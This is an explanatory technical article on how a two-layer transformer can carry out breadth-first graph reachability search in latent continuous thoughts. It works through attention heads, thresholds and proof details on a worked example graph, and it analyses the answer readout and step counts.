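# How a transformer can carry out breadth-first graph search in latent thought steps, and what its attention patterns show

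## What are latent thoughts, and what does it mean to search a graph with them?

A latent thought is a hidden vector that a language model outputs and then takes back as its next input, without turning it into a word. Most language models that reason step by step write each step as text and use that text as input for the next step. Since 2024, researchers have also trained models to do some or all of the intermediate work in latent thoughts, which many papers call continuous thoughts. People can't read these vectors as they would a sentence, so what the model does with them is an open question.

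One proposed answer is that the model runs a search. Given a list of facts such as "every terpus is a brimpus" and a question whose answer lies several facts away, a model that writes its steps usually has to pick one fact to follow next. A vector can hold several candidates at once, so a chain of latent thoughts might follow every branch from the starting point at the same time, which is called breadth-first search. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a two-layer transformer can work this way. Researchers disagree about whether trained models do. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) found signs of it in small models trained from scratch, but not in pretrained models adapted to use latent thoughts.

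### What a transformer computes

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special markers. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position. The top layer's output at the last position is the hidden state from which the model predicts the next token. To do this, the model computes one number for every token in its vocabulary and turns those numbers into probabilities.

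Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a small network (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP) then reworks the vector at each position separately. For attention, the layer multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices and so gets a query, a key and a value. The query of position $i$ meets the key of every position $j$ up to and including $i$ itself, never a later one. Their inner product is the attention logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits into attention scores, which are positive and add up to one:

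$$s_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l)}$$

Position $i$ then receives the sum of all the values, each weighted by its score, and the layer adds this sum to what the position already held. A layer usually runs several of these operations side by side, each with its own matrices; these are its attention heads. (Most transformers in use also divide the logit by a constant, which Zhu and colleagues leave out of their theory.)

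A lower attention score doesn't necessarily mean a weaker match, because a place's score also depends on the logits of the other places. Suppose a position can attend to three places, with logits 2, 2 and 0. Their scores are about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. If we add a fourth place, also with logit 2, the first place's logit stays the same, but its score falls to 0.32 because three places now split most of the attention instead of two.

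### Written steps and latent steps

When a model reasons in writing (chain-of-thought reasoning), it turns the final hidden state at each position into a single token, and that token's embedding becomes the next input. If the hidden state reflected several plausible next steps, or doubt about which one was right, the token doesn't carry that information forward. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, locates this loss at the moment of decoding. The loss is only partial, because later positions can still attend to what the lower layers computed at that position, but they don't receive the final hidden state itself.

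When a model uses latent thoughts, its output vector at one position becomes the input vector at the next, in place of the embedding of a chosen word. Some methods first pass the vector through a learned function, as *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) notes in its general definition. Most work on latent graph search builds on Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which feeds the vector back without such a function. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*.

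A Coconut model switches between ordinary text and a latent mode. A marker after the question starts the latent mode, and a second marker ends it after a number of latent thoughts. Hao and colleagues tried letting a small classifier decide when to stop, but a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well, so they used that.

Training is harder, because nobody has examples of good latent thoughts to learn from. Hao and colleagues began with written solutions and removed them piece by piece:

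1. At first the model trains on questions with the full written solution.
2. In the next stage one or more latent thoughts take the place of the first written step, and the model learns to produce the remaining steps and the answer.
3. Each further stage replaces one more written step, until only latent thoughts stand between question and answer.

The training loss covers only the text that comes after the question and the thoughts. It therefore trains each thought to help predict that text, not to encode the reasoning step it replaced. The loss can still shape the thoughts because they are plain vectors, and the error signal passes back through them. Training is slower, since a model with $n$ thoughts needs $n+1$ passes, one after another. The training stages are also necessary. When Hao and colleagues trained models with latent thoughts but only on questions and final answers, those models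 did no better than models without any reasoning steps.

Each written solution follows a single path to the answer. If a Coconut model explores several paths, it has learned to do so without examples of exploration.

### Reachability and breadth-first search

A directed graph is a set of nodes with one-way edges between them. Graph reachability is the task of deciding whether a directed path leads from a given root node to another node. In the version discussed here, the model is given a root and two candidate nodes, exactly one of which is reachable from the root, and must identify the reachable one.

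This small graph will serve as the example throughout:

S→A, S→B, A→C, B→C, B→D, D→G, X→Y

The root is S and the candidates are G and Y. The right answer is G, by way of B and D.

A searcher that follows one path at a time has to choose between A and B at S. If it takes A, it reaches C and is stuck, so it must go back and try B. From B it may run into C again before it tries D and finds G. Three moves would have been enough, but the searcher can't tell from the edges out of S which way to go, so it needs either to look ahead or to be able to back up.

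Breadth-first search starts with only the root. In each round, it follows every edge out of the nodes it has reached, instead of choosing one, and adds the nodes those edges lead to. After $c$ rounds, it has reached all nodes within $c$ steps of the root. The frontier is the set of nodes added in the latest round, which are exactly $c$ steps from the root. A frontier edge is an edge that starts at a frontier node.

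| Step $c$ | Reached set | Frontier | Frontier edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | S | S→A, S→B |
| 1 | S, A, B | A, B | A→C, B→C, B→D |
| 2 | S, A, B, C, D | C, D | D→G |
| 3 | S, A, B, C, D, G | G | none |

The search reaches G at step 3. It never reaches Y, because Y's only incoming edge starts at X, and no path leads from S to X. Node C has two incoming edges from the frontier at step 1 but enters the reached set only once.

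In each round, the search only has to check whether each edge starts at a node already in the set. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) calls this local search. It contrasts this with the global planning needed by a model that can keep only one path, which must consider the structure of the whole graph to choose well, or else backtrack. An ordinary computer program still has to go through the edges of a round one by one. The hope is that a model can complete a whole round in a single latent thought, however many edges the round involves.

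To search breadth-first, a latent thought has to hold a whole set of nodes in one vector, which it can do as a weighted sum of their embeddings. Suppose the set is S, A and B, and all node embeddings have length one and are orthogonal to each other. Then the sum $(S + A + B)/\sqrt{3}$ has an inner product of about 0.58 with each of S, A and B, and zero with every other node. Attention takes inner products, so it can tell which nodes are in the set. Researchers call such a sum a superposition. (In interpretability research, the word often refers to the broader idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions; here it means only the sum.) A model could also write out the whole reached set in words, using one or more tokens per node, but the written solutions in Coconut's training data don't do that.

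### ProsQA and the case study behind the hypothesis

Hao and colleagues built a set of questions, ProsQA, to require this kind of search. The questions use invented words, so a model can't rely on knowledge of the world. One example gives 23 statements, among them "Tom is a terpus" and "Every terpus is a brimpus", and asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The written solution takes three steps, from Tom to terpus, from terpus to brimpus and from brimpus to lempus. But the statements also make every terpus a fompus, a gerpus and a lorpus. Two of those don't help and the third is a detour, so a model that writes out each step has plenty of chances to go wrong.

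The program that generates the questions starts with two separate nodes and adds new ones at random, each with edges from existing nodes. It chooses deeper nodes more often so that the paths grow long. Many of the new nodes descend from only one of the two starting nodes. The first starting node becomes the person in the question, the right candidate descends only from that node, and the wrong candidate descends only from the other. The edge X→Y in the example above corresponds to the second starting node and its descendants. On average, a graph has 23 nodes and 36 edges, and the shortest path to the answer is 3.8 steps long. There are 17,886 training questions and 500 test questions.

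Hao and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-2, a small pretrained language model, on these questions. The version that wrote out its steps often used edges that weren't in the graph or ended at the wrong node. The Coconut version was more accurate and took 0.15 seconds per question instead of 0.47.

To examine what the latent thoughts contained, a variant of Coconut was trained to keep practising the earlier stages, so that it could be switched back to text after any number of thoughts. In one test question, Alex has four outgoing edges, to lempus, grimpus, zhorpus and sterpus. The model that wrote out its steps reached a dead end and made up an edge to continue. Coconut reached the wrong node when it switched to text after one latent thought, but answered correctly after two.

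After one thought, the model's next sentence has the form "every [something] is a [something]", and Hao and colleagues measured the probability of each of the four words in the first slot. Lempus got 0.33, grimpus 0.32, zhorpus 0.16 and sterpus 0.01. After two thoughts, most of the probability was on a single word one step further out, rorpus. They interpreted this pattern as a search tree, in which the model keeps several branches open and drops the bad ones. Sterpus's low probability fits this reading, since it has no outgoing edges and is easy to rule out. The same narrowing between the first and second thoughts appeared across the test set as a whole. They compared the process to breadth-first search, except that the model seemed to favour promising nodes.

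The search hypothesis comes from this case study, but the study is weak evidence for it because the figures are next-word probabilities. When three next words are plausible, any language model will spread its probability over them, whether or not its hidden vector holds a set of nodes to expand in the next step. Even so, *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of the field, still presents breadth-first search as something that Coconut demonstrated.

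### The prompt, position by position

In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu and colleagues removed the English from the task to make it simple enough to prove things about. Each node is one token, and each edge is three: the source node, the target node, and an edge token that marks the end of the edge. The edge token is the same for every edge, but it comes after both of the edge's nodes, so it can attend to them.

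The prompt consists of a start marker, the edges, a question marker, the two candidates, a reasoning marker, and the root. With $m$ edges, that makes $3m + 6$ tokens. The example graph has seven edges, so its prompt has 27 tokens. Edge S→A occupies positions 2 to 4, with its edge token at 4, and the last edge token, for X→Y, is at 22. The question marker is at 23, G and Y are at 24 and 25, the reasoning marker is at 26, and S is at 27. An average ProsQA graph, with 36 edges, would need 114 tokens.

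Zhu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from scratch on only the 14,785 ProsQA training questions that have three or four steps. These models are very different from a fine-tuned GPT-2, which has twelve layers and was pretrained on a large amount of English text before being trained on ProsQA.

Thoughts are numbered from zero. Thought 0 is the embedding of the root, which is already at the end of the prompt. Thought 1 is the first vector the model produces. In the example it goes to position 28, and thought $c$ goes to position $27 + c$. In the theory, thought $c$ holds the reached set for step $c$, and the model uses its frontier edges to make thought $c+1$. The frontier edges of thought 1 are A→C, B→C and B→D, and by attending to them from position 28 the model includes C and D in thought 2. One step later the edge D→G adds G, so thought 3, at position 30, contains one of the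 two candidates but not the other.

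## How can two layers of attention expand the search by one step?

For the example graph, one pass through the transformer has to turn thought 1, at position 28, into thought 2. The model must find the five edges that start at S, A or B, fetch the nodes they lead to, and add those nodes to the ones it already has.

A single layer of attention has trouble expanding the search because an edge's two nodes are at different positions. In the edge B→D, for example, B is at position 14, D at position 15 and the edge token at position 16. Thought 1 contains B's embedding, so position 28 can find position 14. But position 14 has no information about D, because D comes later and a position can't attend to later ones. Position 15 contains D, but it has no information about B until a layer of attention has run, so position 28 can't pick it out. Zhu and colleagues use the first layer to copy both nodes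 onto the edge token, so that the second layer can find the edge by its source and read its target.

They wrote down every weight matrix by hand, mostly in an appendix, and proved that the resulting transformer works. Gu and Fu (2026) point out in *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* that a result like this shows that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

### Four blocks in every vector

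Zhu and colleagues divide each vector into four blocks. The content block holds a token's embedding or, for a thought, a sum of node embeddings. Two buffer blocks start empty and serve as storage. The last block holds the position encoding, a pattern of numbers that marks the vector's place in the sequence.

All token embeddings have length one and are orthogonal to each other. This makes the algebra exact, but it requires each of the first three blocks to have at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens. The example has 13 tokens: eight nodes, the start, edge, question and reasoning markers, and an answer marker that follows the last thought. Its vectors therefore need at least 39 entries, plus the position block. One vector can hold any set of nodes only because its number of entries grows with the number of nodes it might have to hold. Zhu and colleagues suggest that in practice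 the blocks could share a smaller space, with directions that are only nearly orthogonal, but their proof uses separate blocks and exactly orthogonal embeddings.

### The attention chooser

The heads in the first layer are all what Zhu and colleagues call attention choosers. Each chooser has a trigger token and a fixed distance $\ell$. At a position that holds the trigger, the head puts almost all its attention on the position $\ell$ places back. Everywhere else, it attends to the start marker at position 1.

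The head finds the right place through the position encodings. Sinusoidal encoding, the kind used in the main proof, describes position $i$ by the cosines and sines of $i$ at several frequencies, rather like a row of clock hands that turn at different speeds. The inner product of two such encodings depends only on the distance between the positions, and it is largest when the distance is zero. Moving every hand forward by $\ell$ places is a rotation, so one fixed matrix turns the encoding of position $j$ into that of position $j+\ell$, whatever $j$ is. The key matrix contains this rotation, and the logit from position $i$ to position $j$ comes out as

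$$q_i \cdot k_j = \eta\,\big(p_i \cdot p_{j+\ell} \;+\; \xi\, w_i\; p_1 \cdot p_j\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the encoding of position $i$, and $\eta$ and $\xi$ are positive constants. The number $w_i$ acts as a switch. It is the inner product of the content at position $i$ with the sum of all token embeddings except the trigger's.

If position $i$ holds the trigger, $w_i$ is zero and only the first term is left, which is largest at $j = i - \ell$. If it holds anything else, $w_i$ is at least one, so with a large enough $\xi$ the second term, which is largest at $j = 1$, outweighs the first. This also works for thoughts. Thought 1 contains three nodes with weight $1/\sqrt3$ each, so its $w_i$ is $\sqrt3$, and every chooser in the first layer makes it attend to the start marker.

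The constant $\eta$ widens the gaps between logits enough that the softmax gives nearly all the attention to the position with the largest logit. If that logit exceeds all the others by 10, a head at position 16 gives its position an attention score of at least $e^{10}/(e^{10}+15)$, or about 0.9993.

### Five heads that copy

Zhu and colleagues use five choosers:

| Trigger | Distance back | What the head copies | Where it goes |
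|---|---|---|---|
| Edge token | 2 | Source node | Buffer 1 |
| Edge token | 1 | Target node | Buffer 2 |
| Reasoning marker | 2 | First candidate | Buffer 2 |
| Reasoning marker | 1 | Second candidate | Buffer 2 |
| Answer marker | 1 | Last thought | Buffer 1 |

Only the two heads triggered by the edge token matter for expanding the search. The other three prepare the readout of the answer. For B→D, the edge token at position 16 gets B from position 14 in its first buffer and D from position 15 in its second. The heads depend on distances rather than absolute positions, so the same weights do this at all seven edge tokens at once.

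Most of these heads aren't needed at most positions. Softmax scores must add up to one, so a head that isn't needed still has to attend to something, and it attends to the start marker. The value matrix subtracts the start marker's embedding, which makes the marker's value exactly zero, so the head adds almost nothing.

Researchers call such a place an attention sink, and they find sinks in ordinary language models too. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a first-layer head in Google's open model Gemma 7B that seems to act only when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the first token and changes very little. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a task in which the model must act only at a trigger. It proves that any single-layer softmax model whose error on this task vanishes must put nearly all its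 attention on a fixed sink at every other position. The zero value used in the construction also resembles what training produces. In the test models of *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), training pushed the value of a do-nothing sink close to zero. This part of the construction is therefore close to what trained transformers do, although none of these findings comes from a model that searches graphs in latent thoughts.

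The scores outside the chosen position are tiny but never exactly zero, so each head also copies faint traces of other tokens. The first layer's MLP removes them. It works out how much of each token every block contains, sets each amount of at least $1/(2\sqrt n)$ to one, and sets everything smaller to zero. Here $n$ is the largest number of nodes a graph may have. A node that belongs to a thought has a weight of at least $1/\sqrt n$, twice the threshold, so it survives. The layer then divides the vector by its length. After this, the edge token of an edge from $s$ to $t$ holds

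$$\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\,\big[\,\text{edge marker},\; s,\; t,\; 0\,\big]$$

in its four blocks. The factor $1/\sqrt3$ comes from the division, because the vector now contains three embeddings of length one. The position block is empty, since the second layer doesn't need it. The thoughts come through the first layer with their content unchanged.

Unlike the MLP in a GPT-2-style model, this one uses a hard step instead of a smooth curve, and its output replaces the vector at that position instead of being added to it. A trained model can therefore only approximate the clean-up.

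Many current language models use rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, instead of adding a position encoding to the input. Zhu and colleagues built a chooser for this case as well. Rotation encodes only the distance between two positions, so where the original chooser would attend to position 1, this one attends to the position farthest back. It does so with the slowest-turning pair of coordinates, which turns so little over the whole sequence that its contribution to the logit keeps rising with distance. This works if the sequence is no longer than the constant that sets the slowest speed, commonly 10,000. Because only the first layer uses positions, the rest of the construction stays the same.

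### Matching sources, fetching targets

The second layer needs one head, and its matrices do little more than pick out blocks:

- The query is the content block. At a thought's position, this is the thought itself.
- The key is the first buffer, multiplied by a constant $\tau$. At an edge token, this is the edge's source.
- The value is the second buffer, which at an edge token is the edge's target. The head writes the result into the content block.

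(The key matrix has one more entry, which links the answer marker to the reasoning marker. It has no effect on the thoughts.)

Write $V_c$ for the reached set at step $c$ and $|V_c|$ for the number of nodes in it. Thought $c$ contains each of these nodes with weight $1/\sqrt{|V_c|}$. The key of edge $j$ contains its source $s_j$ with weight $\tau/\sqrt3$. All embeddings are orthogonal, so the inner product is just the product of the two weights if the source is in the reached set, and zero if it isn't:

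$$q \cdot k_j = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\tau}{\sqrt{3\,|V_c|}} & \text{if } s_j \in V_c \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Positions other than edge tokens also get a logit of zero from a thought, because their first buffers are empty. The only exception is the answer marker, which comes after all the thoughts, so the thoughts can't attend to it.

Suppose the thought stands at position $i$, and $k$ edges start in the reached set. With $a = \tau/\sqrt{3|V_c|}$, the softmax gives each of those edges the score

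$$\frac{e^{a}}{k\,e^{a} + (i-k)}$$

and gives every other position $1/(k\,e^a + i - k)$. When $\tau$ is large, the $k$ matching edges share practically all the attention and get about $1/k$ each. The head then adds up their targets with these scores, and one pass has followed every edge out of the reached set, however many there are.

These formulas do not include distance from the root. An edge that starts at the root gets the same logit as an edge that starts at a newly reached node, so the construction does not favour frontier edges. At thought 1, the edges S→A and S→B receive 40% of the attention, although they lead only to nodes the search has already reached. At thought 2, C has no outgoing edges, so D→G is the only frontier edge, and it receives a sixth of the attention.

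With this design, the search can't easily expand only the newest nodes, because thought $c$ is a sum with equal weights and nothing in the query marks some nodes as newer than others. A model could in principle compare the current thought with the previous one, which is still one position back in the sequence, but earlier thoughts have empty buffers, so the second layer can read nothing from them. Expanding old nodes again does no harm here, because the MLP caps the weight of every node. Trained two-layer models do give frontier edges extra attention, but this proof doesn't explain why.

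### The filter, and one full step in numbers

After attention, the content block at the thought's position holds the old and new nodes with unequal weights, plus small weights on nodes that don't belong there. The second MLP works like the first. It reads the weight of each token, sets weights of at least $1/(4n)$ to one and smaller weights to zero, and rebuilds the sum from the remaining tokens. The layer then divides this sum by its length, which gives every remaining node the same weight.

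For the example, take $\tau = 30$. Thought 1 contains three nodes, so the logit for matching edges is $30/\sqrt{9} = 10$. Five edges match: S→A, S→B, A→C, B→C and B→D. The other 23 of the 28 positions have a logit of zero, so each matching edge gets the score

$$\frac{e^{10}}{5\,e^{10} + 23} \approx 0.19996$$

and every other position gets about 0.000009. An edge token holds its target with weight $1/\sqrt3$, so each matching edge adds about $0.2 \times 0.577 = 0.115$ to its target. With eight nodes, the threshold is $1/32$, or about 0.031.

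| Node | In thought 1 | Added by attention | Sum | After the threshold | In thought 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.577 | 0 | 0.577 | 1 | 0.447 |
| A | 0.577 | 0.115 | 0.693 | 1 | 0.447 |
| B | 0.577 | 0.115 | 0.693 | 1 | 0.447 |
| C | 0 | 0.231 | 0.231 | 1 | 0.447 |
| D | 0 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 1 | 0.447 |
| G | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0 | 0 |

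C gets twice as much as D because two edges lead to it. The traces of G and Y come from the edges D→G and X→Y, and from the reasoning marker, which has both candidates in its second buffer. These traces are about 3,000 times too small to pass the threshold. The five remaining nodes form a vector of length $\sqrt5$, and dividing by that length leaves each with a weight of 0.447.

S is in thought 2 only because the layer adds the result of attention to what the position already held (the residual connection). No edge leads to S, so attention alone would lose it after one step. Gu and Fu trained models with a related design, with a separate layer for each search step, on random 50-node graphs. The cosine similarity between the first thought and the ideal sum was 0.91 with the residual connection and 0.27 without it.

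The search depends on the MLP making the weights equal. If we removed the MLP but kept the division by length, D would enter thought 2 with a weight of about 0.10, and A and B with about 0.59 each. An edge's logit depends on the weight of its source node, so D→G would have a logit of about 1.7, compared with 10.3 for the edges out of A and B. After the softmax, their scores would differ by a factor of more than 5,000. D→G would get a score of roughly 0.00006, compared with 0.17 in the full construction, and the search would practically stop before it reached G.

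Uneven weights would also favour nodes with many incoming edges, such as C. Zhu and colleagues raise this problem in *Emergence of Superposition*, where they analyse a simplified second layer without an MLP. The index-matching logit is their term for how strongly the layer has learned to match a node in the thought with the edges that start there. If this logit grows too large, nodes with many incoming edges crowd out the others.

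### From one step to all steps

The full claim, Lemma 2 of *Reasoning by Superposition*, is that there are weights for which every thought is exactly the equal-weight sum over the reached set:

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

where $u_v$ is the embedding of node $v$. The argument is an induction. The formula holds for thought 0, which is just the root. If it holds for thought $c$, the second layer adds the target of every edge that starts in $V_c$. The old nodes and these targets together are all the nodes within $c+1$ steps of the root, which is $V_{c+1}$. The filter and the division make the weights equal, so the formula holds for thought $c+1$ too.

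In the appendix, Zhu and colleagues carry out the proof slightly differently. They put all the ideal thoughts in their positions at once and show that the output at each position is the ideal thought for the next. Because no position attends to later ones, one pass over the whole sequence gives the same result as producing the thoughts one after another.

It matters that the formula holds exactly, because each thought is the input for the next and small errors could build up over a long search. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) describes this problem in networks that repeatedly feed a vector of real numbers back into themselves. When such a network ran depth-first search, its margin between a node's right parent and a wrong one shrank deeper in the search tree, until the network output the wrong parent. Mohsenvand's solution is to pass only yes-or-no bits from one round to the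 next. The hard threshold has a similar effect here, since it removes the stray traces after each step and leaves every node either in the set with full weight or out of it. A trained model with a smooth MLP doesn't have this guarantee.

### How large τ has to be

With $\tau = 30$, the attention in the example becomes less sharp with every step:

| Thought | Reached nodes | Logit | Matching edges | Score of each | All other positions together |
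|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 17.32 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.0000004 |
| 1 | 3 | 10.00 | 5 | 0.200 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.75 | 6 | 0.166 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 6 | 7.07 | 6 | 0.166 | 0.003 |

The logit falls because a thought always has length one. As it holds more nodes, it contains less of each and matches any single edge more weakly. This graph is small enough that, if the first layer works exactly, even $\tau = 3.3$ keeps the reached nodes above the threshold and the others below it. But with 100 reached nodes, $\tau = 30$ would give a logit of only 1.73, and a matching edge would get less than six times the score of an arbitrary position.

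Gu and Fu bound the share of attention that goes to non-matching positions. If $k$ of $K$ positions match, and their logits exceed all the others by at least $\Delta$, the other positions together get at most $(K-k)\,e^{-\Delta}/k$. For thought 1 this comes to 0.0002, as in the table. To keep this share small, $\Delta$ has to grow with the logarithm of the number of competing positions. Mohsenvand states the same rule for attention in general. At a softmax temperature of one, as here, singling out one item among $n$ requires a lead of more than about $\log n$.

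Zhu and colleagues only require $\tau$ to be "large enough". Their formulas allow a more definite answer. They want the stray weight on any node to stay below $1/(16n)$, and for a sequence of length $T$ it is sufficient to choose

$$\tau = \sqrt{3n}\;\ln(16\,n\,T)$$

The square root compensates for the weaker signal from each node when the thought holds up to $n$ nodes, and the logarithm accounts for competition in the softmax. Together they give about 41 for the example, about 89 for an average ProsQA graph, and about 1,000 for a graph with 1,000 nodes and 1,600 edges. These values are conservative, as the 3.3 above shows, but the required strength does grow with the size of the reached set. Gu and Fu also find that the attention strength needed at a given step in their own design grows with the square root of the number of nodes reached. Each of their layers can learn its own strength,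 whereas Zhu and colleagues' construction uses the same two layers to produce every thought, so one $\tau$ has to work for the largest possible reached set.

No fixed $\tau$ is enough for graphs of every size. According to *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), softmax attention inevitably spreads out as the input grows, and a trained head can become sharper only by increasing its weights. In Mohsenvand's example, a layer with hand-set weights for the card game SET had its sharpness tuned for 8 cards and began to make mistakes at 48. Zhu and colleagues' theorem therefore fixes a maximum sequence length and a maximum number of nodes in advance. One set of weights handles every graph within those limits, but larger graphs need new weights.

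### A step in the proof that fails for dense graphs

The threshold of $1/(4n)$ has to lie below the weight of every new node. In Proposition B.4, Zhu and colleagues argue that it does, because a new node's weight before the filter is at least $1/(\sqrt3\,|\Delta_c|)$, give or take the stray weight, where $\Delta_c$ is the set of nodes that edges from the reached set lead to. This set has at most $n$ nodes, so the weight would be at least roughly $1/(\sqrt3\,n)$, which is above the threshold.

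But attention divides its weight among edges, not among the nodes they lead to. If $k$ edges start in the reached set, a new node with only one incoming edge gets about $1/(\sqrt3\,k)$, and $k$ can be larger than the number of targets. In the example, five edges lead to four different nodes at thought 1. By the bound, D should get a weight of at least 0.144, or 0.137 after subtracting the permitted stray weight, but it gets 0.115. The step still works because 0.115 is well above the threshold of 0.031.

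The search can fail in a dense graph. The weight $1/(\sqrt3\,k)$ drops below $1/(4n)$ once $k$ exceeds $4n/\sqrt3$, which is about $2.3n$. (If we count the stray weight that the proof allows for, the guarantee already ends at about $1.85n$.) One example is a graph with seven nodes and 21 edges. Five of the nodes, including the root, each have an edge to the other four. One of the four non-root nodes also has an edge to a sixth node Z, the right answer, and the seventh node Y is isolated and serves as the wrong candidate. After one step the search has reached the first five nodes, so all 21 edges match. Z gets a weight of about 0.027, which is below the threshold of $1/28$, or about 0.036, so the filter removes it. Since the thought then stays the same, the filter removes Z again at every later step, and the search never finds the right answer, however large $\tau$ is.

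A lower threshold repairs the proof. A graph with $n$ nodes and no repeated edges has at most $n^2$ edges, so a threshold of $1/(4n^2)$ is always low enough if the stray weight stays below $1/(16n^2)$. Keeping it below that level only requires increasing $\tau$ by a further $\sqrt{3n}\,\ln n$. The lemma and the theorem therefore still hold, with slightly different constants. The original threshold also works for typical ProsQA questions, because their graphs have about $1.6n$ edges on average, which is below both limits even if all of them start in the reached set.

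## How does the model read out the answer, and how many steps does it need?

After three thoughts, the search on the example graph has reached G but not Y. Thought 3 also holds five other nodes with the same weight as G, so the model has to compare the thought with the two candidates to answer.

### Counting the right candidate twice

In Zhu and colleagues' construction, the answer marker follows the last thought, at position 31 in the example. The same two layers that expanded the search now process the marker:

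1. In the first layer, one head copies thought 3 into the marker's first buffer. Two other heads have already stored G and Y in the second buffer of the reasoning marker.
2. In the second layer, the answer marker attends to the reasoning marker, and the head adds G and Y to the answer marker's content block.
3. The last MLP sets every weight above the threshold to one, in the content block and in the first buffer, and adds the two blocks together.

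With $\tau = 30$, the answer marker's logit for the reasoning marker is $30/\sqrt{3 \cdot 7} \approx 6.5$, which gives an attention score of about 0.96. (The published proof leaves out the factor $\sqrt3$, which makes no difference if $\tau$ is large enough.) The remaining attention leaves traces of at most 0.002 on other nodes, far below the threshold of 0.031. The MLP then produces these sums:

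| Token | From the last thought | From the stored candidates | From the marker itself | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S, A, B, C, D (each) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer marker | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This vector has length $\sqrt{2^2 + 7} = \sqrt{11}$, and the layer divides the vector by this length. The rows of the readout matrix are the token embeddings, so the number the model computes for each token is that token's weight. G gets $2/\sqrt{11} \approx 0.60$ and Y gets $1/\sqrt{11} \approx 0.30$. Greedy decoding, which picks the token with the largest number, returns G.

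In general, the right candidate gets $2/\sqrt{|V_C|+5}$ after $C$ thoughts, and the wrong one gets half of that. The margin is therefore $1/\sqrt{|V_C|+5}$, which shrinks as the reached set grows. It is 0.30 in the example, 0.20 with 20 reached nodes and 0.03 with 1,000. Greedy decoding still works because the ratio stays at two to one. Sampling doesn't work with these weights, since a softmax over the 13 tokens in the example would give G a probability of only 11%. Multiplying the readout matrix by 30 would raise this to more than 99.9%, but larger reached sets need a larger factor.

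The readout also assumes that exactly one candidate is reachable. If both were reachable, they would tie with a weight of two. If neither were, both would tie with every reached node at a weight of one, and the model would still output some token. To decide whether a single node is reachable, the model would need a different readout, such as a test of whether that node's weight is twice the answer marker's.

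The same tie occurs if the search stops too early. After two thoughts, the reached set contains neither G nor Y, and eight tokens tie for the highest weight, at $1/\sqrt8$. Getting close to the target does not help in this construction. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) reports a similarly sharp limit in a trained model that reuses its layers for each thinking step. The model could answer reachability questions that needed $N$ steps when it had $N$ thinking steps, but with one fewer its accuracy fell to chance.

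### What Theorem 1 says

The main theorem of *Reasoning by Superposition* combines the search and the readout. Fix a maximum sequence length $T_{\max}$, which covers the prompt, the thoughts and the answer marker, and a maximum number of nodes $n_{\max}$ that is smaller than the vocabulary size $|\mathrm{Voc}|$. Then there are weights $\theta$ for a two-layer transformer and a readout matrix $W_O$, both independent of the graph, such that

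$$\mathrm{TF}_{\theta,\,C,\,W_O}(h_1, \dots, h_{t_0}) = c_{i^*}$$

for every directed graph with at most $n_{\max}$ nodes, every root, every pair of candidates of which exactly one is reachable, and every number of thoughts $C$ that exceeds the graph's diameter. The left side is the token that greedy decoding picks after $C$ thoughts, given the prompt embeddings $h_1$ to $h_{t_0}$, and $c_{i^*}$ is the reachable candidate. The vectors have $d = O(|\mathrm{Voc}|)$ entries, which means at most a constant times the vocabulary size.

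The diameter $D$ is the largest distance between any two nodes that a path connects. It is 3 in the example, so the theorem as stated requires four thoughts. The proof, however, only requires the number of thoughts $C$ to be at least the distance from the root to the correct candidate. Three thoughts are therefore enough in the example, and $D$ thoughts are always enough. Extra thoughts do no harm, because the reached set stops changing once the search has found every reachable node.

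The theorem doesn't say how to choose $C$ without knowing the diameter. To be safe for every graph with $n$ nodes, $C$ must be at least $n-1$, which is 22 for an average ProsQA graph and far more than a typical question needs. The model could stop when two successive thoughts are the same, but the construction doesn't include such a rule.

### Why $D$ against $n^2$ is not a separation

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer with a constant number of layers can solve reachability in $O(n^2)$ written steps. Zhu and colleagues compare their $D$ latent steps with this result, the best they knew for written steps. Since $D$ is always less than $n$, latent steps appear to have a large advantage.

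But both figures are upper bounds on the number of steps needed. A more efficient written search might take far fewer than $n^2$ steps, and only a lower bound could rule that out. Zhu and colleagues leave such a bound to future work.

The same components allow a shorter written search. Suppose the two-layer transformer has a second token for each node, used only for writing, and starts by writing the root. At each step, a head in the first layer attends evenly to the nodes written so far and so obtains their sum. The second layer follows all the edges out of the nodes in this sum, as it would for a latent thought. The MLP removes the nodes already written, and the model writes one of the new ones, using a fixed order to break ties. Once no new nodes remain, the answer marker reads the result as before.

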